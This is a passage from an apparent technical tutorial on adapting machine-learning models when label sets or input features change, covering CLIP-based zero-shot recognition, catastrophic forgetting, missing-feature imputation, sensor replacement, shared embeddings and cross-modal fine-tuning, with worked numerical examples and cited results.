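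Accuracy can be misleading here, because a model that never labels an input as unknown may still do very well on the shared classes. Researchers often use the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on the shared classes and accuracy on the unknown ones. A model that classifies 90% of dogs and horses correctly but recognises only 10% of zebras as unknown has an H-score of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 18%.

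Much recent work starts from vision-language models such as CLIP, which are trained on captioned images to score how well an image matches a text. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (2025) cites a result in which CLIP, without any adaptation, clearly beat earlier adaptation methods on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. The comparison used the same classes in both settings, so it does not show how well CLIP rejects unknown classes. If a developer gives CLIP only the names "cat", "dog" and "horse", it will label a zebra as one of the three.

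For universal adaptation, *Target Semantics Clustering via Text Representations for Robust Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's image and text networks with LoRA and puts all extra target classes into one unknown class. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2025) works on the labels and needs no training. It covers closed, partial, open and mixed partial-open settings, so it suits a developer who does not know in advance how the source and target classes relate. Benchmark results may overstate how well such methods detect new classes, because a class missing from the source may still have appeared in CLIP's training data, and recognizing a familiar class without its name may be easier than detecting a new one.

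### Recognising classes from a description

Zero-shot recognition replaces examples of the new class with a description, such as the attributes mentioned earlier. A common method gives each pair of an input x and a class y the score

score(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here θ(x) is the list of features the backbone produces, φ(y) is a list of numbers that describes the class, and W is a table of weights that connects the two. The developer learns W from the source classes, which have labelled pictures, and then inserts the description of a new class.

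Suppose that there are two attributes, striped and hoofed, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The source classes are cat (−1, −1), horse (−1, +1) and tiger (+1, −1), and the new class is zebra (+1, +1). The backbone measures three features: contrasting lines, long legs and whiskers. Training on the source has produced these weights:

| Feature | Striped | Hoofed |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting lines | 2 | 0 |
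| Long legs | 0 | 1 |
| Whiskers | 0 | −1 |

For a new picture, the backbone gives θ(x) = (0.8, 0.9, 0.1). Multiplying by W gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for striped and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for hoofed. The scores are then:

- zebra: 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4
- tiger: 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8
- horse: −1.6 + 0.8 = −0.8
- cat: −1.6 − 0.8 = −2.4

The model correctly predicts "zebra". Multiplying W by the zebra's description first gives (2, 1, −1), which is the row of head weights that the old network lacked. W in effect turns a description into a new row of the head.

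The method requires each attribute to vary among the source classes. If these had been cat, dog and horse, none of them striped, W could not have learned which features indicate stripes. The descriptions must also distinguish the classes. A donkey has the same two attributes as a horse and would always get the same score, so the developer would need another attribute, such as long ears. When the model chooses among both old and new classes, it often favours the old ones, because training raised their scores directly.

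CLIP uses ordinary text for the descriptions. As *Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains, one network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a sentence such as "A photo of a zebra". CLIP predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. It needs no separate W because training on captioned pictures has already made the two lists comparable. Changing the label space therefore only requires changing the sentences, such as adding one for a new class.

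New class names can fail for several reasons:

- The name may be ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, though a longer description often solves this.
- The name may be rare in captions, as many technical terms are, so the text network has little basis for connecting it to a picture.
- The classes may differ in ways that captions seldom mention. Few people write down the exact stage of a tumour or the model year of a part.
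- The label may have a local meaning. "Grade B" in one factory's quality system says nothing about appearance to anyone outside it.
- The picture may not show the answer. Whether a patient will return within 30 days depends on much more than an X-ray, and a better description does not add the missing information.

In all but the first case, a few labelled examples will probably help more than rewording the name, but they cannot make up for information missing from the input.

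### Adding classes without losing the old ones

In the cases so far, the new labels have replaced the old ones, so it didn't matter if the model lost its earlier abilities. Often, though, a developer needs the model to handle both the old labels and the new ones. A system that recognises cats, dogs and horses may have to recognise zebras as well, and the original training pictures may no longer be available.

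If the developer fine-tunes the whole network on zebras alone, the training loss doesn't measure performance on the other animals, so the model can reach a perfect loss by predicting "zebra" every time. Even if the developer trains on several new classes, fine-tuning may change the backbone features that the old rows of the head depend on. When a model loses earlier abilities in this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

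An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how severe the problem can be, although it added no classes. They divided a ten-class collection of pictures among 20 participants so that each had mostly a few classes, and each participant then fine-tuned a copy of a shared model. The resulting models were right about 87% of the time on their own participant's pictures but only 17% on everyone else's, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Training the head first, as LP-FT does, raised accuracy on other participants' pictures by only one percentage point. LP-FT protects the features, but it does not stop the head from learning that most classes are now rare.

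A safer option is to freeze the backbone and the old rows and train only a new row for zebras. The scores for cat, dog and horse then stay the same, so the model cannot start confusing cats with dogs. It can still label a cat, dog or horse "zebra" if the new row's scores are too high, and the frozen features may not separate zebras from horses well.

To update the backbone as well, developers can keep a small sample of old pictures and mix them into the training. If they cannot store any, they can train the new model to give the same outputs as the old one for the old classes, or add a penalty for moving the parameters:

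loss on the new examples + (δ/2) × ‖θ − θ_old‖²

A large δ helps preserve accuracy on the old classes but limits how well the model can learn the new ones. The developer still needs some labelled examples of the old classes to choose δ, because accuracy on the new classes doesn't measure what the model has forgotten.

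## New features, same labels

In Case 3, the labels mean the same as before, but the inputs have changed form. The hospital's readmission model adds up 20 weighted columns, so if a second hospital doesn't record one of them, one term of the sum has no value. If the second hospital has only X-rays, none of the terms has a value. The program may still run if the new input happens to contain 20 numbers, but it might multiply a blood pressure by the weight for age.

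The developer needs some link between the two feature spaces. Without one, the developer can learn at most how common each label is from the source data. For example, the data could show that 11% of patients return, but not which X-rays belong to those patients.

Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, distinguishes two situations with the example of a sensor network that monitors a forest for disease. If some of the old sensors still work after others have run out of battery, the old and new inputs partly overlap, and the features from the surviving sensors link the two. If every sensor has been replaced, the old model is generally no help unless some objects have been recorded with both the old and new features.

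### Filling in a missing column

Suppose the source rule is y = 2a + b, and the target data includes only a. In the source, b averages half of a, and a averages 2, so b averages 1 overall. The developer has several options for a target record with a = 4.

| Method | Value used for b | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 0 | 8 |
| Fill with the overall average | 1 | 9 |
| Predict b from a | 2 | 10 |
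| Drop b and retrain on a alone | none | 10 |

The last two are right on average, but individual predictions will be wrong whenever b differs from half of a, because that variation is lost.

Retraining requires the labelled source records. A developer who has only the finished model must instead fill in a value for b. Predicting that value from a requires some records that contain both features, and it assumes that the relationship between them is the same in the target. If b averages only 0.1a there, the correct average at a = 4 is 8.4. Predicting b still gives 10, which is now worse than the 8 from filling in zero. The developer can't detect this problem from the target records, because they don't contain b.

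Predicting the column and retraining without it give the same answer here because the rule is linear. With other models, the answers can differ. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk of readmission when a blood value is below 100 and a 50% risk when it is above. The target hospital doesn't measure this value, but among patients similar to the one being assessed, 70% have a value of 80 and 30% have a value of 130. The average value is 95, so filling in the average gives a risk of 10%. Averaging the model's outputs gives 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%.

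*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) recommends averaging the outputs for this reason. In its tests on logistic regression, two established methods for filling in missing values were no better than simpler ones at reproducing the original predictions, even though they take the features' distribution into account.

*Boxer* (2020) shows how a good method for filling in a missing feature can still fail for one group. A classifier for poisonous mushrooms had to work without the colour column. *Boxer* compared two ways to fill it in on 2,000 mushrooms: using the most common colour, or using a decision tree to predict the colour from the other features. Predicting the colour was better on every measure except recall, which matters most if people will eat the mushrooms. Most of the new errors were on white mushrooms, because the tree never predicted white for any of them.

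*Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) compared filling in missing values with using "reduced models", separate classifiers trained for each pattern of missing values. According to *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (2018), reduced models did best, and filling worked well when other columns contained much the same information as the missing ones. Twenty columns have 2²⁰ possible patterns, about a million, so training a model for each is impractical. But if one column disappears for good, only one reduced model is needed.

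*Missing Features Reconstruction and Its Impact on Classification Accuracy* (2019) studied the loss of entire columns, from one to half of them, with six kinds of classifier. Simple linear regression was generally a good way to reconstruct the missing columns.

### How much accuracy models lose

In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 12 tabular datasets. They trained each model on all the columns, then replaced a growing share of the test columns with each column's average in the training data, or its most common value if the column was categorical. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on the four datasets with yes-or-no labels. The losses are relative, so a loss of 7.6% would reduce an accuracy of 90% to about 83%.

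| Model | 20% of columns removed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 21.8% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| CatBoost, another tree method | 3.5% | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| TabPFN, 2023 version | 4.8% | 11.8% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Simple neural network | 2.4% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| TabLLM, a language model adapted to tables | 2.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 6.6% |

A model that loses little accuracy when columns are removed isn't necessarily a good one. On the tables with numerical labels, removing 80% of the columns raised CatBoost's error by 135%, yet it was still the second best of 20 models. The error of a neural network called NODE rose by less than 1%, but it came 14th because it had been inaccurate from the start. On the yes-or-no tables, by contrast, XGBoost fell from third place to last.

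TabLLM's figures call for some caution. When Cheng and colleagues replaced every column, all records should have looked identical, so no model could have done better than always guessing the most common class. Yet TabLLM lost only 8% of its accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its ninth place out of 24 on the complete tables. That ranking suggests it had been doing better than guessing.

The loss depended mainly on which columns disappeared. It had a correlation of 0.74 with the removed columns' total correlation with the label, and removing the least relevant columns sometimes improved the results. Models retrained on the remaining columns did consistently better than models trained on all the columns and given averages for the missing ones. However, the main results all use averages, so they give little evidence of how well a developer would do by predicting the missing columns. The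 tests also predate the current tabular foundation models.

The old model can ignore new columns, but Diao, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OEBench* that this wastes information, while retraining the model to include them may make it forget what it had learned.

Zhou describes a method for developers who know in advance which columns will survive, perhaps because they know the sensors' battery lives. While all the old columns are still available, they train a full model and a small model that uses only the surviving columns. The training minimises

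error of full model + error of small model + α × disagreement between them + penalty on large weights

In the running example, the small model would learn y = 2.5a. After the change, the developer trains a third model on the surviving and new columns together and combines its predictions with the small model's.

### When the sources have fewer columns than the target

Sometimes the target dataset has all the columns and the source datasets lack some. For example, a hospital may record 20 columns for its few patients, while several partner hospitals have many patients but record only some of those columns. *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression*, published in September 2026, develops a method for this case.

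The method first fills in each source's missing columns as linear functions of the columns it has. Suppose the target rule is again y = 2a + b, and a source records only a. The developer fills in b = g × a for some number g, so the target rule predicts y = (2 + g)a in this source. If the source's own records show a slope of 2.5, the mismatch is

h = |2.5 − (2 + g)|

and g = 0.5 makes it zero. With more columns, h is the sum of the absolute differences between the coefficients.

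The best g can differ from the one that predicts b best. Suppose b still averages half of a, but the effect of a itself is 2.3 in this source instead of 2. The slope is then 2.8, and g = 0.8 removes the mismatch, although it overstates b. Ordinary imputation would call for g = 0.5, which can't be estimated from this source alone because it never records b.

The method then weights each source record according to how plausible its label is under the target rule compared with the source's rule. It discards records where the two rules disagree too much, then fits one regression to the target records and the remaining source records.

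Transfer helps when the mismatches are small. With many columns, the main condition is that the smallest h times the sum of all the h values is at most on the order of log(p) / n, where p is the number of columns and n is the number of records per source. One very close source can therefore compensate for others further away. The proof of this faster rate also assumes that only a few columns affect the label and that the source features are normally distributed.

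Even if every source is misleading, the estimate improves with more data at about the same rate as it would from the target alone. This limits negative transfer in large samples, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular small sample will benefit.

Some coefficients also benefit more than others. In one simulation, the target had 20 records and each of ten sources had 70. All ten sources recorded the first column, but only one recorded the fifth, so 720 records included the first column and 90 included the fifth. The estimates of the first column's coefficient were more accurate than those of the fifth's.

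The researchers also predicted the activity of the gene HES5 from 153 other genes in two target brain tissues, using 11 other brain tissues as sources. For both targets, the method had a lower test error than a standard sparse regression trained on the target alone. Its error was still lower after they removed another 30% of each source's columns, although it then used fewer of the source records.

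These results don't cover the reverse case, where the target lacks columns that the source has. An earlier linear method by Chang and co-authors covers it, but requires the features to be related in similar ways in both settings, which is hard to verify.

### When new sensors replace old ones

If an operator installs new sensors shortly before the old ones wear out, both will run for a while. Hou, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams*, use this period to keep the old model working after its inputs have disappeared. While both sets of sensors run, a program learns a linear map from the new readings to the old ones:

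choose M to minimise the sum of ‖old reading − Mᵀ × new reading‖²

With one sensor of each kind, M is a single number, the sum of new × old divided by the sum of new². Suppose the new sensor reads 1, 2 and 3 when the old one reads 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0. Then M = 27.9 / 14 ≈ 2, and a later reading of 5 from the new sensor is converted to about 10 before it goes into the old model.

Once the old sensors stop, two models make predictions. The old model uses the reconstructed readings, and a new model learns from scratch on the new readings. Hou and colleagues take a weighted average of the two predictions. After each record, the program receives the true label, multiplies each model's weight by e^(−η × loss), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For 1,000 records, η is about 0.074. If the old model's loss is always 0.2 and the new model's is always 0.8, the old model's weight rises from 50% to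 51% after one record and to about 90% after 50. As the new model improves, the weights can shift towards it.

For losses between 0 and 1, Hou and colleagues prove that

total loss ≤ total loss of the better model + √(T × ln 2 / 2)

where T is the number of records after the change. For 1,000 records, the extra term is at most about 19, or 0.019 per record, so the combination is never much worse than the better model.

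Hou and colleagues also propose choosing one model at random for each record, with probabilities based on the weights. The guarantee for this method compares it with a stronger competitor, which uses the old model until the best possible moment and then switches to the new one. They call this guarantee tighter, but its extra term is larger, at about 68 for 1,000 records. The guarantee is therefore better only when switching at the right moment would reduce the loss enough to make up the difference.

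The table shows accuracy after the change on four of the 29 classification datasets. The first two are small tabular datasets with artificial new features, and the last two contain news articles whose language changes.

| Data | New model alone | Old model on reconstructed inputs | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 76.7% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Svmguide3 | 68.0% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| English to French | 90.2% | 84.9% | 90.3% |
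| Italian to Greek or German ("GR") | 84.9% | 73.6% | 84.9% |

The old model was useful on the small tables, where the new model had only a few hundred records to learn from. With thousands of news articles, the new model soon overtook it. The weighted average kept up with the better model in both cases.

The researchers fitted the reconstruction using 5 or 10 pairs for the small tables and 50 for the news articles. A least-squares map has a single solution only if there are at least as many pairs as new features, but most of the small tables had more new features than pairs, and the news articles had more than 11,000 new features. The artificial features were linear mixtures of the old ones, which suits a linear map. A further test used real radio antennas, which the researchers replaced, to track moving goods. The combined methods again did about as well as the best alternative.

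The method needs a true label soon after every prediction, so a 30-day readmission model would adapt late. *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution* (2019) notes another weakness, which is that if old sensors fail at different times, all the old and new features may never be available together.

### Connecting wholly different inputs

When source and target share no features, the method depends on what kind of link the developer can obtain.

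**Canonical correlation analysis**, or CCA, uses paired data without labels. It finds a weighted sum of the old features and a weighted sum of the new ones that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

choose u and v to maximise the correlation between u · x_old and v · x_new

It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The developer trains a classifier on the old sums, using the source labels, and applies it to the new sums.

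Suppose an old record contains a blood value t, while the new system stores two numbers, t + r and r, where r is a reference level that varies between machines. The difference between the two numbers is t, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can be used to find it because it correlates perfectly with the old column. A classifier trained on t then works on the difference.

CCA fails when there are too few pairs. With ten pairs and nine unrelated new columns, some weighted sum of the new columns will normally match any old column perfectly, even if all the numbers are random. More pairs or a penalty on large weights reduces this problem. CCA also ignores the labels, so it may find a strong connection that is useless for the task, such as one that only reflects the time of day when both machines took their measurements. Ordinary CCA finds only linear connections, but Bao and colleagues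 describe a deep version that trains one network for text and another for images, and uses CCA to match their representations of paired examples layer by layer.

**Feature augmentation** replaces the pairs with a few target labels. The original version, by Daumé, assumes that both settings have the same features. As Jing Zhang and colleagues explain, it copies them into a longer list:

source: [x, x, 0]  target: [x, 0, x]

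A classifier learns one set of weights for the first copy, which both settings share, and separate weights for the source-only and target-only copies. If the right weight for a feature is 2 in the source and 3 in the target, the smallest weights that fit both are about 1.67 for the shared copy, 0.33 for the source copy and 1.33 for the target copy, so the shared weight accounts for most of what the settings have in common.

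With different features, the first copies would have different lengths and meanings. Duan, Xu and Tsang therefore added two matrices in 2012, P and Q, which turn both inputs into lists of the same length:

source: [P x_old, x_old, 0]  target: [Q x_new, 0, x_new]

Training learns the matrices and the classifier together. The labels are the only connection between the two spaces, and with two classes they show only which inputs should get high scores and which low. A Q that turns 1,000 image features into ten shared ones has 10,000 entries, too many for a handful of labels to determine.

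**Supervision transfer** uses a network trained on labelled colour images to train another for depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. Gupta, Hoffman and Malik introduced it in 2015. The developer needs pairs of colour and depth images of the same scenes, but no depth labels. The colour network, f, stays fixed while the depth network, g, learns to reproduce one of its internal layers:

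minimise the sum of ‖g(depth image) − f(colour image)‖²

The developer can then attach the colour network's remaining layers or train a new head on a few labelled depth images. Poorly aligned pairs make the targets wrong, because the depth image may show a chair where the colour image shows a table. Information that exists only in colour doesn't transfer. If half of the tomatoes of a given shape are ripe, and the colour network represents ripe as 1 and unripe as 0, the depth network can do no better than output 0.5 for all of them. The depth network also inherits the colour network's mistakes.

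**Intermediate data** connect two spaces when there are no direct pairs. In the earlier example from Bao and colleagues, where tagged photographs link texts to images, the method builds a table G that relates images to tags and a table F that relates documents to tags, then approximates both with shorter lists of numbers:

minimise λ‖G − UVᵀ‖² + (1 − λ)‖F − WVᵀ‖² + a penalty

U describes the images, W the documents, and V the tags. Because V appears in both terms, the documents affect how the method represents the images. If "beach" and "surf" appear in the same documents, they get similar lists in V. The method then represents a photograph tagged only "beach" similarly to one tagged only "surf". It adds this information to the target images' own features before training the classifier.

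The link fails if a tag means different things in the photographs and the documents. If most photographs tagged "jaguar" show cars while the documents discuss animals, the method will connect them anyway. People also tag what they find interesting, so the tags may leave out details a classifier needs.

### Using only the old model's predictions

Most of these methods need the source data or access to the source model's internals. A hospital that buys a risk score from a company may have neither. The August 2026 method by Kwon and Ham needs only the source model's predictions, many unlabelled pairs and a few labelled target examples.

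They split the quantity to be predicted, the average label for an object with new features x, into two parts:

g(x) = h(x) + δ(x)

Here h(x) is the average prediction the old model would make for such objects, and δ(x) is the average error of those predictions. In the earlier blood-value example, h was 22%. If 25% of these patients actually return, δ is 3 percentage points.

The method estimates the two parts separately:

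1. It runs the old model on the old half of each pair and trains a network to predict the result from the new half. This gives h without any labels.
2. It subtracts h from the labels of some of the target examples and trains a second network to predict the remainder, δ. The other labelled examples decide whether adding this correction reduces the error.

This avoids the problem with filling in averages. A developer who reconstructs the blood value as 95 and gives it to the old model gets a prediction of 10%. The few target labels then have to correct a gap of 15 points instead of 3. If the old model is linear or the new features determine the old ones almost exactly, reconstruction can work just as well.

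Kwon and Ham prove that, for large enough samples, the expected squared error is at most

cost of learning h + the smaller of (2 × average δ², cost of learning δ) + C / √n

where n is the number of labelled target examples and C is a constant. The cost of learning h falls as the number of pairs grows. The middle term is small if the old model was already accurate, or if its errors follow a simple pattern that a few labels can reveal. The last term is the price of using some labels to decide whether to apply the correction.

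They prove that, under stricter conditions, the method's worst-case error shrinks faster than that of any method using only the labelled examples. Pairs must be abundant, δ must be easier to learn than h, and learning from labels alone must be slow enough that the C / √n term doesn't cancel the advantage. If these conditions don't hold, the theory doesn't establish which approach is better.

They tested the method on estimating chlorophyll in the ocean from a new satellite sensor, which had only 198 labelled measurements. Two older sensors recorded different wavelengths and had models trained on 12,903 and 3,880 labelled measurements. For each older sensor, they also had about 60,000 unlabelled measurements paired with the new sensor's, from a time when both were operating. Transfer from either old model gave a lower error than training a network on the new labels alone or reconstructing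 the old inputs. A weighted average of the two transfers did best.

The comparison included only neural networks, which are often not the best choice for 200 rows. Gains over a tree model or a tabular foundation model might be smaller. The guarantees assume that the distribution of the old features given the new ones is the same in the pairs as in the target. If a developer of self-driving cars creates the pairs in a simulator that renders rain badly, h may be wrong on rainy days, and a few labels from dry days won't correct it.

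### Shared embeddings

A developer can avoid building a new link between kinds of input for each task by using a model that already places them in one space. CLIP does this for images and text. It is trained to give an image an embedding similar to its caption's and dissimilar to those of other captions. ImageBind, which Meta released in 2023, extends this to six kinds of input, including sound and depth. Its training pairs images with each of the other five, so a sound and a sentence can be compared even if training never paired them.

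A developer could then, in principle, train a head on labelled texts and use it on images, but the embeddings of different modalities (kinds of input) tend to occupy separate regions. Liang and co-authors described this "modality gap" in 2022 and traced it to the networks' random starting values and the training objective, which preserves the separation.

A two-number embedding shows the consequences. Let the first number be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second be 2 for images and −2 for texts. Measured by the cosine of the angle between embeddings, the similarities to a picture of a dog are:

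- a picture of a cat: 0.6
- the word "dog": −0.6
- the word "cat": −1

The model still matches the picture to the right word, because the gap affects both words equally. But a search through a mixed collection of images and texts would rank the cat picture above the word "dog".

A head trained on one modality can also fail on another. Suppose a developer trains a head on images and it learns the score 2 × first number + second number − 2, where a positive score means "dog". The second number is 2 for every image, so the last two terms cancel and the head labels every image correctly. For the word "dog", the first number is 1 and the second is −2, so the score is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 and the head labels it "cat".

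Subtracting each modality's average embedding needs only unlabelled data, and it removes the gap in this example if both modalities contain equal numbers of cats and dogs. However, as with the batch averages in test-time adaptation, it also removes useful information if class frequencies differ between the modalities, for example if most images show dogs and most texts describe cats.

The information in a shared embedding also depends on what the two items in each training pair had in common. Training an embedding to match images with captions does little to preserve details that captions seldom mention. A few labelled target examples can show whether the embedding contains the details the task needs.

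### When one kind of input is missing

Some models use several kinds of input, such as an X-ray and a patient record, but one of them is missing in deployment. A shared embedding doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose the X-ray alone was enough to predict the label in training, so the model learned to ignore the record. If the X-ray is missing and the program inserts an average one, every patient gets the same prediction. A model trained only on records might have done much better.

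In 2022, Ma and co-authors tested transformers, a common type of neural network, that combined text and images. The models were sensitive to missing inputs, to a degree that depended on how they combined the two. The best way of combining them differed between datasets, even for the same model, so no single design was reliably safe. Today's models are much larger, and the size of the effect may have changed.

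A developer who expects missing inputs can prepare for them by randomly removing one kind of input during training, so that the model also learns from the others. This works best if the gaps in training resemble those in deployment, because the reason an input is missing can itself be informative, as with the missing laboratory tests. The developer can also train a separate model for each combination of inputs, which takes three models for two kinds of input and 15 for four. With either method, the developer can measure how much accuracy is lost by testing on each incomplete combination, since average accuracy on complete records doesn't include that loss.

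## New features and new labels

In Case 4, which Zhang, Liu and Suen call the most difficult, both the inputs and the labels change. The methods for Case 2 rely on the inputs staying the same, and those for Case 3 rely on the labels doing so, so each handles only one of the two changes.

The hospital example shows what is missing. The old model predicts readmission from 20 columns, while the target hospital has X-rays and wants to know which of five complications a patient will develop. Suppose the developer has enough paired data to estimate the chance of readmission from an X-ray. They also know how common pneumonia is among patients who return and among those who don't, so they can combine the two:

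P(pneumonia | X-ray) ≈ P(return | X-ray) × P(pneumonia | return) + P(no return | X-ray) × P(pneumonia | no return)

If 30% of returning patients and 5% of the others develop pneumonia, a patient with a 20% chance of returning has a 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% chance of pneumonia. But this formula can never give less than 5% or more than 30%, even for an X-ray that plainly shows the disease, because it uses the X-ray only to estimate the patient's chance of returning.

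The developer therefore needs to carry over something more general than the old predictions. It could be outside knowledge about sensors and labels, the backbone of a large network, a model trained on many formats together, or a procedure for learning from examples.

### Outside knowledge: from one home's sensors to another's

Hu and Yang (2011), in *Transfer Learning for Activity Recognition via Sensor Mapping*, tried to recognise what people were doing at home from sensor readings. Their labelled source data came from a laboratory flat at MIT and covered 89 activities. They used two targets, each with different sensors, a different list of activities and no labels. One was the flat of a man living alone, with 14 sensors, and the other was a dataset of 12 morning activities recorded with radio tags.

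The method first links the sensors. It scales all readings to between 0 and 1 and measures how often each value occurs during each source activity. It does the same for a stretch of target readings and calculates

distance = Σ (P − Q) × log(P / Q)

where P and Q are the shares of each value in the source and the target. Suppose a source sensor is on for 80% of the time during cooking. A target sensor that is on for 70% of the time has a distance of about 0.05, and one that is on for 20% has a distance of about 1.66.

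Two sensors can be related even when the distance between their readings is large, because one may be the reverse of the other, like motion sensors mounted in opposite directions. Hu and Yang therefore collect the activities of the K most similar and the K least similar source sequences. They add K more by dynamic time warping, which stretches one series of readings to fit another, so that 0, 1, 0 matches 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 exactly. This helps when sensors take readings at different rates. The most common activity among the 3K candidates becomes a provisional label.

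This label still comes from the source's list of activities. To translate it, Hu and Yang count web pages that mention the two activities, x and y:

distance(x, y) = [max(log f(x), log f(y)) − log f(x, y)] / [log N − min(log f(x), log f(y))]

Here f(x) is the number of pages that mention x, f(x, y) is the number that mention both, and N is the total number of pages. Suppose there are 10 billion pages, of which a million mention one activity, 100,000 mention the other and 10,000 mention both. With logarithms to base 10, the distance is (6 − 4) / (10 − 5) = 0.4. If only 100 pages mentioned both, the distance would be 0.8.

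The method then chooses the sequence of target labels with the smallest total distance. The total includes the distance between each provisional label and its replacement, and the distance between each new label and the one before it. The distance from a label to itself is zero, so the method switches activities only when that lowers the total. The developer can then train an ordinary classifier on the target readings with these labels.

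The table shows accuracy for different values of K. In the "same labels" columns, the source was half of the target home's sensors, and the target was the other half. The baseline needs no labelled readings and infers activities from the names of the objects people use.

| K | Flat, same labels | Morning activities, same labels | Flat, new labels | Morning activities, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
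| 5 | 55.8% | 52.1% | 59.8% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 53.4% | 57.5% | 61.2% |
| 15 | 67.3% | 55.3% | 51.0% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 68.2% | 57.2% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Baseline | 47.3% | 42.8% | 47.3% | 42.8% |

With a good choice of K, the method beat the baseline by 12 to 18 percentage points even though both spaces had changed, but with K = 20 it did worse than the baseline on both targets. K = 20 was the best setting when the labels were the same, so a developer who relied on results from that easier problem would have made the worst choice and, without target labels, could not have noticed. A few labelled readings from the target home would at least have helped to choose K, but Hu and Yang did not test how well a classifier trained only on such readings would do.

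Another weakness is that the web counts measure how often people mention two activities together, not how alike the activities are. "Cooking dinner" and "washing dishes" appear together on many pages but involve different sensors. Hu and Yang also acknowledge that their main assumption, that source and target are "different but related", is hard to check in practice. *Instilling Social to Physical*, a later paper by Wei, Zhu and colleagues, draws on social media for the same kind of task because labelled sensor data are scarce. A language model could now supply better distances between activities than page counts do, but the sensor map would still need to be checked.

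### Fine-tuning a backbone on another kind of input

A large network may be useful for inputs that look nothing like its training data. ORCA, a method that Shen and co-authors published in 2023, adapts such a network in three steps:

1. The developer adds a new head for the target labels and a new embedder, which turns target inputs into lists of numbers of the size that the backbone expects.
2. They train the embedder until the embedded target data resemble embedded data of the kind that the backbone already knows, such as photographs.
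3. They fine-tune the whole network on labelled target examples.

In the second step, the developer can't match labels by name, because "pneumonia" has no counterpart among the labels of ordinary photographs. ORCA instead represents each label by the set of examples that have it. The squared distance between a source example (x, y) and a target example (x′, y′) is

‖x − x′‖² + (distance between the inputs labelled y and the inputs labelled y′)²

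The distance between the two datasets is the smallest average of this quantity over all ways of matching source examples with target examples. It is small when the target classes form clusters in roughly the same places as the source classes, but the matched classes may have nothing in common. If X-rays with pneumonia are matched with pictures of frogs, what the network has learned about frogs won't help it recognise pneumonia. Only general abilities, such as detecting edges or repeated patterns, could be useful.

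Shen and co-authors reported state-of-the-art results on three benchmarks covering more than 60 datasets from 12 kinds of data. However, the alignment step may not explain these results. In 2024, García-de-Herreros and co-authors removed or varied parts of the method and found that training the embedder first did not help on two-dimensional data such as images. On one-dimensional data such as signals, some of this training was necessary, but more of it did not improve results. Fine-tuning the network made the biggest difference on four of the six datasets they tested.

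### How to tell whether anything transferred

A fine-tuned network also learns from the target labels, so a good result doesn't prove that the source helped. If the developer fine-tunes the whole network, they need to compare it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same target data, as they would to detect negative transfer. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reports such a comparison for images of single cells. One network reached 91.4% accuracy with pretrained weights and 88.0% from a random start, so pretraining removed about 28% of the errors, even though the randomly initialized version trained for longer. A much smaller pretrained network reached 90.0%, which also beat the large one trained from scratch. These inputs are still images, so the gain may be larger than it would be for a completely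 different kind of data.

If the developer freezes the backbone, they should compare it with a frozen backbone whose weights are random. Even random layers mix the inputs in many ways, and a trained head can often find a useful combination. Suppose a frozen pretrained backbone gives 85% accuracy, a random one gives 82%, and a head attached directly to the inputs gives 60%. Pretraining accounts for only three points of the 25-point improvement. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies this control to seven pretrained networks for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly temperatures. Each network has five random counterparts with the same design and preprocessing, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky set of weights.

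Using a language model to forecast time series is a severe test because it changes both the inputs, from words to measurements, and the outputs, from the next word to the next value. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, adapted Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. They divided the range of measurements into 1,024 bins and represented each bin with one of the model's existing tokens (units of text). They then trained the model on time series and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights.

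When all weights in both networks were trained, the random network needed 6.8 times as many training steps as the language model to reach the same error. When the language model's middle layers were frozen and only its input and output layers were trained, the random network, still with all its weights trained, needed 2.3 times as many. The frozen layers were therefore useful without further training, but most of the speed-up came from adjusting them.

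Roger and colleagues suggest that text and time series share patterns such as repetition, trends and long-range dependence. To look for these patterns, they passed ordinary text through the unchanged language model and trained a single linear map to turn its internal signals into curves that resembled real time series. The 1,920 resulting curves had 686 different real series as their closest matches, compared with 54 when the model had random weights. The resemblance was loose, with an average squared error of 0.72 on new text, where a flat line at the average would have scored 1.

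They also used the text-based curves to forecast real series. For each of 500 series, they found the curve that best matched the first half and used the rest of that curve to predict the second half. The average squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for repeating the last observed value. But the text-based forecast was better for only 37% of the series, and repeating the last value is a weak baseline.

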